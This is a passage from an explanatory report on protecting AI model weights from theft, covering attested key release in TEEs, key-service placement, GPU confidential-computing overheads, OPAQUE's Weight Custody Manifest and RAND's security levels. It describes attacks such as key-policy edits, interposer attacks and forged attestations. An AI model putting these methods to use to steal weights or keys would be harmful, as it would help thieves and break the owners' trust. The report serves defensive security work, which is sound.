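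In principle, a computer could calculate on weights that stay encrypted, which is called homomorphic encryption. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on private model serving, reports that one such system generates only about 0.2 tokens (word fragments) a second. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and the design is meant to confine them to the TEE.

The program inside the TEE decrypts the weights and runs the model. It can communicate with the outside only through a narrow channel to the host. The program is not secret and contains no keys, so the same program can serve many models. It must use the decrypted weights only for inference, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party that relies on it to be able to inspect its source code.

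### Attested key release, step by step

The design builds on envelope encryption, in which a key in the KMS encrypts the data key, d. It adds a temporary key pair that the TEE program creates. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public half, p, but only someone with the private half can decrypt it.

1. The host copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key into the TEE.
2. The TEE program creates the temporary key pair and keeps the private half to itself. The hardware then signs an attestation document that contains hashes of the running software together with p.
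3. The program sends this document and the encrypted data key to the KMS over an encrypted connection.
4. The KMS checks the hardware's signature and compares the hashes with the values its policy allows.
5. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key. It returns Encrypt(p, d).
6. The program recovers d with the private half and decrypts the weights in the TEE's memory.

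The host relays all of these messages, and the attacker may control the host. Because p is inside the signed document, an attacker who replaced p with their own public key would invalidate the signature. An attacker who replayed an old, genuine document would receive a data key that only the original TEE could decrypt.

An intruder who steals the identity of one of the 500 machines that serve the 2-terabyte model might still copy the encrypted weights, but the KMS would not unwrap the data key without evidence from an approved TEE. The intruder could instead start the approved program on genuine hardware, and the KMS would release the key to it. They could then query the model but not obtain its weights, unless a flaw in the program leaked them.

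Cloud customers can already buy much of this. In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for its virtual machines (AWS, 2025). A customer builds a machine image, calculates a measurement of its contents and configures the KMS to accept requests only from machines with the same measurement. AWS stores the approved measurements in the key policy, which the key's administrators can edit.

### Three places for the KMS

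Pattern Labs and Anthropic favor a KMS because a good one never discloses its top-level keys, so decrypting the weights requires permission under a policy instead of a copy of the key. They compare three places where the KMS could run.

#### The cloud's own KMS

The cloud provider's service is the most convenient choice because it may already support attestation checks. But it leaves the weights accessible to the provider and to anyone who takes over the developer's cloud account, both of whom are untrusted under the threat model.

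The paper illustrates the second danger with a hypothetical attacker who takes over a developer's AWS administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and identifies the KMS key that protects them. "With a simple policy edit", they give themselves permission to decrypt the weights, then do so. Datadog had already shown the same kind of edit working in an Azure vault.

Attestation does not protect a key from someone who can edit its policy, because the attestation requirement is part of that policy. In the earlier example, three accounts could use a key and twelve others could edit its policy. Requiring attestation would make the three accounts useless to a thief, but a thief who controlled one of the twelve could remove the requirement.

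Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that customers of Google Cloud's Confidential Space service can have Intel verify a TEE before keys are released to it. Customers then rely less on Google to judge the evidence, but anyone who can edit the key's policy can still remove the requirement for evidence.

#### A separate KMS run by the model's owner

The developer can run its own KMS on a machine it controls, either on its premises or in another cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That is true of an attacker who has taken over the cloud account, but whoever administers the separate KMS can also change its policy. The benefit therefore depends on giving the two systems different administrators and logins.

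This placement also improves on the external key stores that cloud providers offer, because a KMS that checks the hardware's signature itself does not rely on the provider to identify the caller, as those stores do. The improvement is smaller if the provider also makes the TEE. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, points out that customers of AWS's TEE service have to trust AWS's hypervisor.

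In return, the developer takes on difficult engineering. Requests have to cross an outside network, and the KMS has to protect its own keys and validate attestation documents correctly. A mistake in validation could let an altered program pass as the approved one. AWS provides built-in checks for its own KMS, but tells customers who use another service to build their own.

#### Inside the TEE

The third option is to run the KMS in the same TEE as the model. The TEE generates the key, and the key never leaves it. An administrator outside the TEE has no key policy to edit and no service to request the key from.

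RAND asks for this kind of isolation at SL4 and SL5, the top two of its five security levels, which cover attackers up to the most capable states. It calls for the weights to be encrypted with a key that the TEE generates and stores confidentially. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that these levels effectively require the third placement. Their reasoning is sound for such attackers, since a state could compromise the cloud provider or recruit an administrator, and use either to make an outside KMS release its key. A separate KMS in its own TEE might also meet RAND's condition, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not discuss that arrangement.

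The main drawback is the risk of losing the key. Some TEEs have no permanent storage and no way to generate the same secret again after a restart. The paper's workaround is a TEE that never shuts down and holds the key in its encrypted memory. A power failure could then destroy the key, so the developer would need several such TEEs in different places or another protected copy of the model.

Sharing the key between machines is also difficult. If 500 machines serve the model from the same encrypted file, each of their TEEs needs the data key. A TEE that holds the key would have to check another TEE's attestation against a list of approved software before passing the key on. Updates raise the same problem, because a new version of the program needs a key that only the old version has. Whoever can approve new versions then has much the same power as someone who can edit a KMS policy. The developer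 cannot remove that power, but it can require several people to approve each version on independent devices.

### How weights can leak despite attestation

Where the KMS runs determines who can order it to release a key. The weights can also leak from the TEE that receives the key, or from copies that never entered a TEE.

#### Old programs and debug mode

Attestation identifies an old program as reliably as a new one. If a developer fixes a flaw in its TEE program, the KMS will therefore keep accepting the flawed version until someone removes it from the policy. An attacker who controls a host could start that version, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe such attacks as potentially "devastating".

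The policy that is easiest to maintain makes this problem worse. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that customers can approve a signing certificate instead of a particular machine image. Customers then don't have to edit the policy at every update, but old images continue to pass until the certificate is replaced. Listing exact measurements lets the developer withdraw one version at a time, but the policy must be edited for every release, so more people or programs may need permission to edit it.

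A simpler mistake is for the KMS to give the key to a TEE in debug mode. Debug mode lets programmers watch what a program does inside the TEE, so anyone who can watch it can see the weights. The paper adds that a system this permissive would probably also allow decryption outside a TEE. A developer can avoid the problem by testing with worthless weights and never approving a debug version for the real ones.

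#### A compromised build system

Attestation shows that a program matches the approved hash, but it doesn't show that the build system was secure. An intruder there could add malicious code before the hash is calculated. The developer would then approve the malicious version, and every later check would succeed.

The paper's strongest remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical program. The developer and the cloud provider each build the program separately and compare hashes of the results, which differ if even one byte does. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished image. The comparison would miss malicious code that came from a tool both parties used, so they also have to vet compilers and other outside software. In 2016, researchers reported that one process for building TEE software downloaded its tools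 over an unencrypted connection.

A program that serves a large language model probably needs many outside libraries, which makes it hard to inspect completely. Trail of Bits advises treating the compromise of any component inside an AWS enclave as a compromise of the whole enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

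#### Copies from training

A model normally exists unencrypted before its developer prepares it for a TEE. Unencrypted copies may remain on training machines or in backups, and a thief who finds one can use it without a key from the KMS.

One remedy is to secure the training systems as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights after encrypting them. The developer then has to be sure it has found every copy. The alternative is to train the model inside TEEs and encrypt it there, so that even the developer's staff never have direct access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this may suit models that require SL4 or SL5, but leave its design to others.

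#### Stolen weights that are still encrypted

An attacker who cannot decrypt the weights today can store them and wait, since the 2-terabyte model fits on one ordinary hard drive. The attacker might later gain access to the KMS, or a mathematical advance or a quantum computer might break the encryption.

The paper allows a developer to keep encrypted weights in less secure storage, but warns that their theft has consequences. The warning is more important for a model with dangerous capabilities, because those may still matter after newer models have made it commercially worthless. When a developer retires a model, it can destroy the top-level key so that a thief who has the encrypted weights can't decrypt them by breaking into the KMS later. This would not protect against an advance that broke the encryption itself. Quantum computers threaten common public-key methods, such as RSA, more than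 AES-256, so a developer should first check how it protects the data key in transit to the TEE.

The size of the weights creates a smaller technical problem. AES-GCM, a common way of using the AES cipher, can encrypt at most about 64 gibibytes in one message, so the 2-terabyte model needs at least 30 messages. Encrypting many models under one key could exceed other safety limits and would increase the damage if that key leaked.

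### Keeping the KMS offline

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a TEE has to decrypt the weights. They also recommend logging every decryption, wherever the KMS runs. An attacker with a stolen identity or a rewritten policy would then have to wait for the KMS to be connected, and an unexpected request during a planned connection would be easier to notice.

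The proposal would not suit a busy public service. If 500 machines each load the model once a day at different times, the KMS receives a request about every three minutes. The developer could restart all the machines within a single hour and keep the KMS offline for the other 23, but a machine that crashed outside that hour would stay out of service until the next day or until someone connected the KMS early. The proposal is much more practical for an unreleased model running on a few machines.

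If a cloud administrator can reconnect the KMS through the control plane, so can an attacker who has taken over that administrator's account. A switch that someone must operate in person, or a separate system with its own administrators, would be a real obstacle to that attacker.

### Extending the TEE to AI chips

Large models do most of their calculations on accelerators, specialized chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). A TEE in the main processor does not automatically cover the accelerators, so the weights could become readable when they leave the TEE.

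Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The accelerator can have its own TEE, with encrypted connections and its own attestation. Alternatively, the system can attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's TEE and block everything else from using it. The weights then travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and they concede that this is "not airtight".

#### Which chips support it

NVIDIA's main data center GPUs have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that this requires a main processor with a suitable TEE from Intel or AMD. On Hopper, the link between the processor and the GPU is encrypted. According to a 2026 talk by the cloud software company Nutanix, Hopper does not encrypt NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. That is a significant gap for a model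 spread over several GPUs.

The next generation, Blackwell, closes it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300 as supported, with encrypted NVLink across up to eight GPUs on the two HGX systems. VentureBeat reported that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends encryption to all 72 GPUs in a rack. By June 2026, Google Cloud had made Hopper GPUs generally available in Confidential Space and was offering the RTX PRO 6000 with confidential computing in preview.

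Support in other companies' chips is less clear. Google says that its Titanium security hardware covers its own accelerators (TPUs) from the sixth generation onward. It also says that in its Private AI Compute service, only attested programs run on TPUs and nobody has administrative access. But after an industry workshop in October 2025, the newsletter author elsiejang1 reported in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. Google may be describing protection for the whole machine rather than a TEE on the chip. *OpenPcc* says the assurances for Private AI Compute are difficult for outsiders to verify.

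AWS emphasizes that no Amazon employee has a way to access data that customers send to its Trainium and Inferentia chips, according to a company statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024). That promise is useful, but it does not provide the protection of a TEE on the chip. Anthropic has partnerships with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, so it could not assume that every accelerator it rents would support the design equally well.

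#### Readable weights in GPU memory

Even a GPU with confidential computing turned on holds the weights unencrypted in its own memory. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that the hardware controls which software may read this memory but does not encrypt it. The GPU reads the weights continually while it generates an answer, and decrypting them on every read would slow it down too much.

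*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states the opposite, that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues are more convincing because they explain the mechanism, and Nutanix also describes a hardware barrier around the memory. Asad and Grunseid tested speed and did not examine security.

The barrier should stop an attacker who controls the host's software, which is the threat this design addresses. It provides less protection against someone who can open the server and probe its memory, and researchers with physical access have also defeated attestation. RAND therefore asks for TEEs with protection against physical attacks.

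### What confidential computing costs on Blackwell

Jain and colleagues write that most inference runs without confidential computing, partly because it slows models by roughly 10% to 20%. More recent measurements on Blackwell suggest the slowdown can be much smaller.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company in the field, tested one server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each task twice on the same hardware and disks, once with confidential computing on and once with it off.

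| Task on B200 GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
| One GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |

The figures for long answers are the most reliable, because they come from five runs in each mode. Many of the other results come from single runs, which varied by about two percentage points.

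The GPU's calculations were almost as fast as before. The delay came from communication, which confidential computing encrypts. Sending the GPU one unit of work took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In an artificial test with about 181 units per step, sending them one at a time made each step 2.4 times as long, but bundling them reduced the slowdown to 4%. Most of the 34% to 39% loss on standard software occurred because the GPU had to wait while each result was copied back to the processor. Moving those copies to a separate process removed nearly all of that loss.

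Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced the speed of the links between them by about 10% to 18%, and software cannot remove this slowdown. Training uses these links heavily, and training on eight GPUs took about 11% to 13% longer in two tests and 24% longer in a third that used lower-precision numbers. A developer that trained models inside TEEs would therefore face a considerably larger slowdown than one that only served them there.

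NVIDIA tested its newer HGX B300 with a model of 397 billion parameters and found performance losses of 1.0% to 7.5%. It advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen settings lost 2% or less, and the average loss was about 3.9%. Both sets of results come from companies that benefit from low figures, but their agreement is still reasonable evidence that confidential computing reduces inference performance only modestly when the software is well adapted. If the 2-terabyte model needs 500 machines without confidential computing, a 3% loss would add about 16 machines, while a 35% loss would add about 270.

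The results do not apply directly to a model of that size. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them hold less than 1.5 terabytes, and the model would have to run across several servers. Confidential computing blocks the usual direct path between GPUs in different servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how the alternative affects performance. The Vera Rubin rack may avoid the problem, since its encrypted links connect 72 GPUs.

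Confidential computing also makes loading the weights much slower. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to a GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second in one test and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 without it. If four servers with eight GPUs each share the 2-terabyte model, each GPU receives 62.5 gigabytes. Loading would take roughly 6 to 18 seconds instead of just over one, not counting the time to read the weights from storage. The delay hardly matters for a machine that loads the model once a day.

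### What the Nitro review established

A developer that uses AWS's KMS or its accelerators also depends on limits that AWS places on its own staff. AWS enforces these limits through Nitro, the custom hardware and small hypervisor underneath its modern virtual machines. In late 2022, AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine the limits.

NCC Group assessed seven claims about the Nitro System. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists them, including that no AWS employee can log in to a host machine and that no administrative interface can reach customers' content there. NCC Group found that the design supported all seven claims, with "no gaps" that would compromise them. The design also has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, although cloud providers often include one for recovery.

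The review was narrower than this result may suggest. Redford and Kuan (2023) relied mainly on interviews with AWS engineers and on AWS's design documents, as they explain in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the report. They did no hands-on testing and did not check in detail whether the finished system matched the design. The review excluded the hypervisor's code, the firmware, the Nitro hardware, the physical security of data centers and the general control plane for AWS's virtual machines.

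Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore overstate the result when they write that a third party verified how AWS implemented these limits. The review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to prevent its own staff from accessing customers' data. It has no bearing on the paper's example of a policy edit, in which the attacker uses the customer's own administrator account without any action by AWS staff.

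AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one part of the system. In June 2026, Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* announced the general availability of a hypervisor component, first presented in 2025, with a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines' data separate. The proof covers the main operations for starting, running and stopping a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proof.

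For now, the component runs only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processors. NVIDIA's confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell requires an Intel or AMD processor, so a developer cannot yet use both protections on the same machine.

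## The Weight Custody Manifest and physical attacks on attestation

Some customers want to run a confidential model on their own machines, often because they can't send their records elsewhere or must keep them in their own country. The developer then has to give them the encrypted weights, and the customer controls both the machines and the building. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released a draft standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM). Like Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, it releases a key only after attestation, so it fails if someone can forge an attestation. A year earlier, researchers had used equipment costing less than $1,000 to copy signing keys from Intel servers, and had forged attestations with them.

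OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the standard because it sells confidential computing for AI. It raised $24 million for that business, according to Intel Capital's *OPAQUE Raises $24M Series B at $300M Valuation to Advance Confidential AI*. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that WCM is a developer preview with a specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that existing products protect the customer from the model, while "WCM protects the model from the customer".

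### What the developer signs

The manifest is a file that accompanies the model. Siddique's article *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) explains that the manifest identifies the weights and contains a policy for releasing their key. The policy lists the hashes of approved serving programs and the evidence a machine must supply about its hardware. It is signed by the developer and by a custodian, who operates the key broker, the service that releases the key. If a bank wanted to run the 2-terabyte model on its own premises, the policy might approve one version of one program and require evidence from both the processor and the GPUs.

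Requiring two signatures improves on a cloud key policy that a single administrator can edit, because an intruder who took over the custodian's systems could not sign a new policy in the developer's name. But Siddique warns that valid signatures alone do not give authority to a policy supplied by the requester, so the broker must already have the approved manifest on record. Anyone who can change that record could substitute their own manifest. The developer should therefore run the broker itself or choose a custodian independent of the customer, and should keep the broker out of any cloud account the customer administers.

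### What the key broker checks

A machine gets the key through much the same exchange as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. The broker also issues a challenge, a single-use random value that the machine must include in its attestation evidence. The broker then checks the signatures, the certificates and their revocation status, and whether the evidence is fresh and matches the policy.

These checks stop a customer from running altered software or passing off another machine's evidence as its own. The developer still has to review the program before signing, because approved software that can export the weights would also pass them.

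### Withdrawing access

A developer can withdraw access from machines that have not yet received the key by having the broker refuse them. On machines that already have the key, WCM requires the serving program to renew its permission at set intervals. If the program doesn't renew in time, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

The program has to enforce this rule against the customer who operates the machine. It needs a clock that the customer can't slow or stop, and it has to erase the key completely. Siddique cautions that a change of status in the Python code does not prove that the key is gone from memory. Erasing the key leaves the decrypted weights in place, so the program has to erase those too. If all of this works, withdrawal is effective against a customer who has breached a contract but has not compromised the TEE.

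Withdrawal achieves very little once the key or the weights have leaked. Shorter renewal intervals do little to prevent a leak when a customer runs the model, because the encrypted weights are already on the customer's own disks. A thief there needs only the 32-byte data key, and can copy it long before the next renewal. Shorter intervals would matter more if the thief had to copy the decrypted 2-terabyte model, which would require a connection of about 4.4 gigabits per second to finish within an hour, compared with 185 megabits per second over a day.

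Renewal also makes the service less reliable. Under ordinary attested key release, a machine that has already loaded the model keeps running if the key service fails. Under WCM, an outage longer than the renewal interval would stop every machine that depends on the broker. Shortening the interval therefore restricts dishonest customers more tightly, but it also lets shorter outages interrupt honest customers.

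### Ninety-one checks and three kinds of hardware

The public test suite contains 91 checks at four levels, with 32 at the first, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. Pogorelec reports that all pass. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, the serving program's later behavior and the lineage of models derived from the original. But they use synthetic evidence, with invented certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones, and they do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. Siddique calls the run "a reference self-test, not independent certification".

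OPAQUE also published a small example that anyone can run. Siddique reports that the broker released a key for the approved program and withheld it when the program's hash changed. The broker and the serving program were part of the same ordinary Python process, and the key was a placeholder. The example shows that the code follows the policy, but it involves no TEE or model weights.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and separate AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence that the protocol can work with genuine attestation, but the account is the vendor's own, and the machines were in guarded data centers. The 2-terabyte model would need more than 20 H100s spread over several servers, which a key exchange on one GPU does not test. OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its toolkit matched across 5,948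 files, as reproducible builds should.

Neither the 91 checks nor the hardware runs show that WCM can keep weights from a customer who opens the server. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature looks the same whether the signing key is still inside the processor or an attacker has copied it. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this problem and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

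### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

A TEE encrypts the data it writes to main memory. On current server processors, writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this regularity as a major cause of the physical attacks. An observer who recognizes repeated ciphertexts can infer some of the secrets behind them without breaking the cipher.

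In 2025, three research projects exploited this weakness with an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot. Their attacks cost far less than the roughly $170,000 at which earlier work had put such equipment. Together, they affected the TEE technologies of both Intel (SGX and TDX) and AMD (SEV-SNP).

| Attack | Systems affected | Access required | Stated cost | Effect on attestation |
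|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4, an older type of memory | Limited physical access to the mainboard | About $50 | Broke AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | Copied an Intel signing key and forged attestations |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with the newer DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Copied Intel signing keys and defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation |

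Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. The researchers told SecurityWeek that the attack gives access to SGX memory in plaintext and works against fully patched AMD systems. Intel and AMD had issued fixes after an earlier attack by the same team, but KU Leuven says Battering RAM shows that the underlying hardware is still vulnerable.

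WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. One of its demonstrations closely resembles the theft of a model's key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes this demonstration, in which the researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain called Secret Network. The network then sent them a secret meant only for machines with a genuine TEE.

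TEE.fail extended this work to newer servers. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. The researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical software hashes, and Intel's verification gave it the highest trust rating. Estimates of the time needed range from three minutes, in an account Schneier published in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual engineer's essay.

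The GPU results matter most for a large model. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said the copied keys let attackers "run AI workloads without any TEE protections" while appearing to use NVIDIA's confidential computing. A WCM policy that requires both GPU and processor evidence might therefore not detect the deception.

#### A software attack in 2026

AMD's signing keys were harder to reach through memory than Intel's. Sakurai explains that Intel's processors hold their attestation keys in main memory while using them, so an interposer can expose them. TEE.fail recovered secrets from protected programs on AMD's newest processors by getting around a feature AMD had added to hide ciphertexts.

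In May 2026, other researchers extracted the root secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC server processors, called Milan, derive their attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the attack, which requires only software. Since AMD derives a separate key for each firmware version, a machine running old firmware could use the secret to appear fully updated. The result applies to an older generation of processors, but physical security would not prevent the attack.

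### Why a copied attestation key is so damaging

An intruder who has copied the attestation key of any accepted processor can sign a statement that the approved program is running in a TEE, even if the machine is an ordinary computer without one. The broker receives a correct answer to its challenge, the expected hash and a signature that traces back to the chip maker, so it encrypts the model's key for the intruder and logs a normal release.

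An intruder with a copied attestation key still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the broker. A customer running the model on its own premises already has both. An outsider would have to obtain them, for example by taking over the identity of one of the 500 machines that serve the 2-terabyte model. Attestation therefore adds almost nothing to the identity check against an intruder who has the key.

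The key can come from a machine the developer never owned, such as a second-hand server of the right model. The key would work against every broker that accepts that type of processor, unless the broker also checks which individual processor signed. The chip maker can revoke the key, but only after somebody discovers and reports the theft.

### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside their threat models. Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement to that effect, and SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. A software update would not fix the problem. Sakurai writes that a proper fix requires a new memory encryption engine in the processor, so existing servers will remain vulnerable. An older version of SGX for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write,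 but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have never covered physical attacks, so the companies' exclusion predates the attacks. But the industry promotes the technology as protection against whoever operates the machine, and an operator can usually open the case. Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on who has access to the building.

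#### A developer's guarded site

The exclusion is reasonable at a site that the developer owns and guards. A dishonest employee would have to bring in an interposer, open a server and attach the device without anyone noticing. The developer can make this difficult with locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone.

Guards can't prevent someone from copying a key out of a server elsewhere and presenting it to the developer's broker, so the broker must also reject every processor the developer does not own. This should be manageable, because the developer can record each processor's identity when installing the machine.

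#### A rented cloud

The largest cloud providers guard their buildings well. The Ritual engineer's essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centers. An outsider has little chance of attaching a device there, but an insider has a better chance, and the attack takes only minutes once someone reaches the right server.

The developer also needs to know that its model is in one of those buildings. According to the essay, an attestation from one of Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines with Intel processors proves that the hardware is genuine but not that the machine belongs to Google, because the firmware Google publishes would produce an attestation that looks the same if run in a basement lab. Azure, AWS and Google's Confidential Space service add their own signatures. These show that the machine is in the provider's cloud, but the developer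 then has to trust the provider as well as the chip maker.

#### A customer's own premises

The exclusion makes least sense on a customer's premises, which is where WCM is supposed to help. The customer owns the server, controls its operating system and can work on it for weeks without anyone objecting. A company or government that wants a model worth many millions can easily afford $1,000 of equipment.

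WCM can still prevent a customer's employees from copying the weights with ordinary administrator rights, so anyone who steals them must do so deliberately and would find it difficult to explain in court. That may be enough for a fine-tuned model sold to a company with a reputation to protect. It would be poor protection for a developer's most capable model if a state might control or infiltrate the customer. For such a model, the developer could insist that the machines stand in a guarded building run by someone else. Seals on the servers would help less, since an intruder can sometimes open even a security product without leaving visible damage, as the nShield appliances showed.

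### Tying attestation to a known machine

WireTap recommended that networks require further permission before trusting a machine, even if its attestation is valid. The Ritual engineer found that every affected network that published a response either already had such controls or added them. Several proposals would let a key broker apply a similar control by checking who is responsible for a machine as well as what it is running.

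Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, uses the unique identity number that each processor includes in its attestation or the accompanying certificate. The organization that operates a machine records this number and signs a certificate for it. When the machine asks for a key, the verifier checks the ordinary attestation, then checks that the processor's number matches the one in the organization's certificate. An attestation key copied from another server fails because the chip maker's certificate links it to a different processor. If the organization sells a machine or suspects an attack, it can also revoke its own certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

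The method works with Intel and AMD processors and, in an emulator, with Arm's planned equivalent. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds. *Mind the Gap* describes an alternative, Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data center's operator. This alternative relies on TPMs, which take 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond. That delay makes no difference to a machine that loads a model once a day, although Sakurai counts it as a drawback. The stronger objection is that TPMs have flaws of their own, as the mistakes disclosed in August 2026 showed.

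Chip makers offer narrower versions. AMD can issue a cloud provider with attestation keys that identify the provider, but the scheme seems to be closed to other organizations. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement covers only Intel processors, but it lets any owner sign for its machines, and Sakurai reports that Intel now ships it with its attestation software. If an owner resets a machine's SGX identity, endorsements of the old identity stop working, which is useful when someone may have copied a key before the owner bought the machine.

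These certificates record only that an organization once registered a machine, not where the machine is, so they remain valid if someone secretly moves it to another building. Sakurai's threat model also excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines. An intruder who used the 2026 attack on AMD's older processors to extract the root secret from a registered machine could impersonate that machine from anywhere. A developer that relies on registration should therefore leave EPYC Milan off its list of accepted processors.

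For a model on a customer's premises, the customer's own certificate gives the developer little assurance, because the customer is the party the developer is guarding against. Somebody else has to register the machines and keep checking that nobody has opened or moved them. The Proof of Cloud project already uses human witnesses to confirm that particular processors are under a particular provider's control. The Ritual engineer objects that checking processors one at a time does not scale, which is true for an open network that anyone may join. A developer placing one valuable model with a handful of customers would have far fewer machines to inspect and could send its own staff. Each inspection, however, would show only that the servers were intact on that day.

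## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

The protection a developer needs depends on who is likely to attack. Locked racks may stop a dishonest technician, but they won't stop a state that can tamper with chips before delivery. The usual scale for matching defenses to attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which is based on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Keeping keys in a KMS is near the bottom of that scale. At the top, a device like an HSM would hold the weights themselves, but RAND knew of no such device.

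### Thirty-eight methods and five classes of attacker

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could help someone steal weights, ranging from stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware is only one of them. RAND cites ChaosDB and the Storm-0558 intrusion as examples of supply chain attacks because the victims relied on Microsoft's services. A developer that rents its HSMs is similarly exposed to its provider's mistakes.

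The report groups attackers into five classes by skill, staff, money, infrastructure and existing access. The lowest class is comparable to one person with several days and up to $1,000. The highest is comparable to 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can probably withstand the corresponding class.

RAND decided which defenses belong at each level by asking experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker. It then assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. The scores summarize opinions and are not measurements. The experts largely agreed about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable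 states.

### What each level requires

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Encryption and keys | Copies and interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 256-bit encryption, all keys in a KMS | Weights only on servers, copies monitored |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights and keys | A few central copies, restricted interfaces |
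| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Key created and kept only in a TEE | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key | An isolated network or HSM-like devices holding the weights |

RAND's key custody requirements begin at SL2, which requires a KMS but does not specify an HSM. A developer that keeps the 2-terabyte model's top-level key in an ordinary cloud KMS therefore meets the SL2 requirement for storing keys. SL2 is not meant to stop insiders, and an intruder with an administrator's account has much the same powers as an insider.

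SL3 deals with such an intruder more directly. RAND treats changes to security settings as sensitive actions, which at SL3 someone from the security team must review before they take effect. Two people must also approve changes to sensitive code, and this rule cannot be bypassed. If a developer applied both rules to its key policies, an intruder who took over one of the twelve accounts that can edit the policy could not add themselves to it without other people reviewing the change.

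#### Limits on what can leave

From SL3 upward, even authorized staff may not read the weights directly unless they work on an isolated network. Otherwise, they can use reviewed software that returns only the model's answers, or run their own code on a machine that sends out very little data. In RAND's example the limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about 570 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief needs a tenth of the data or less, because a model can still work well when its weights are stored less precisely, but even a tenth would take about 57 years to copy.

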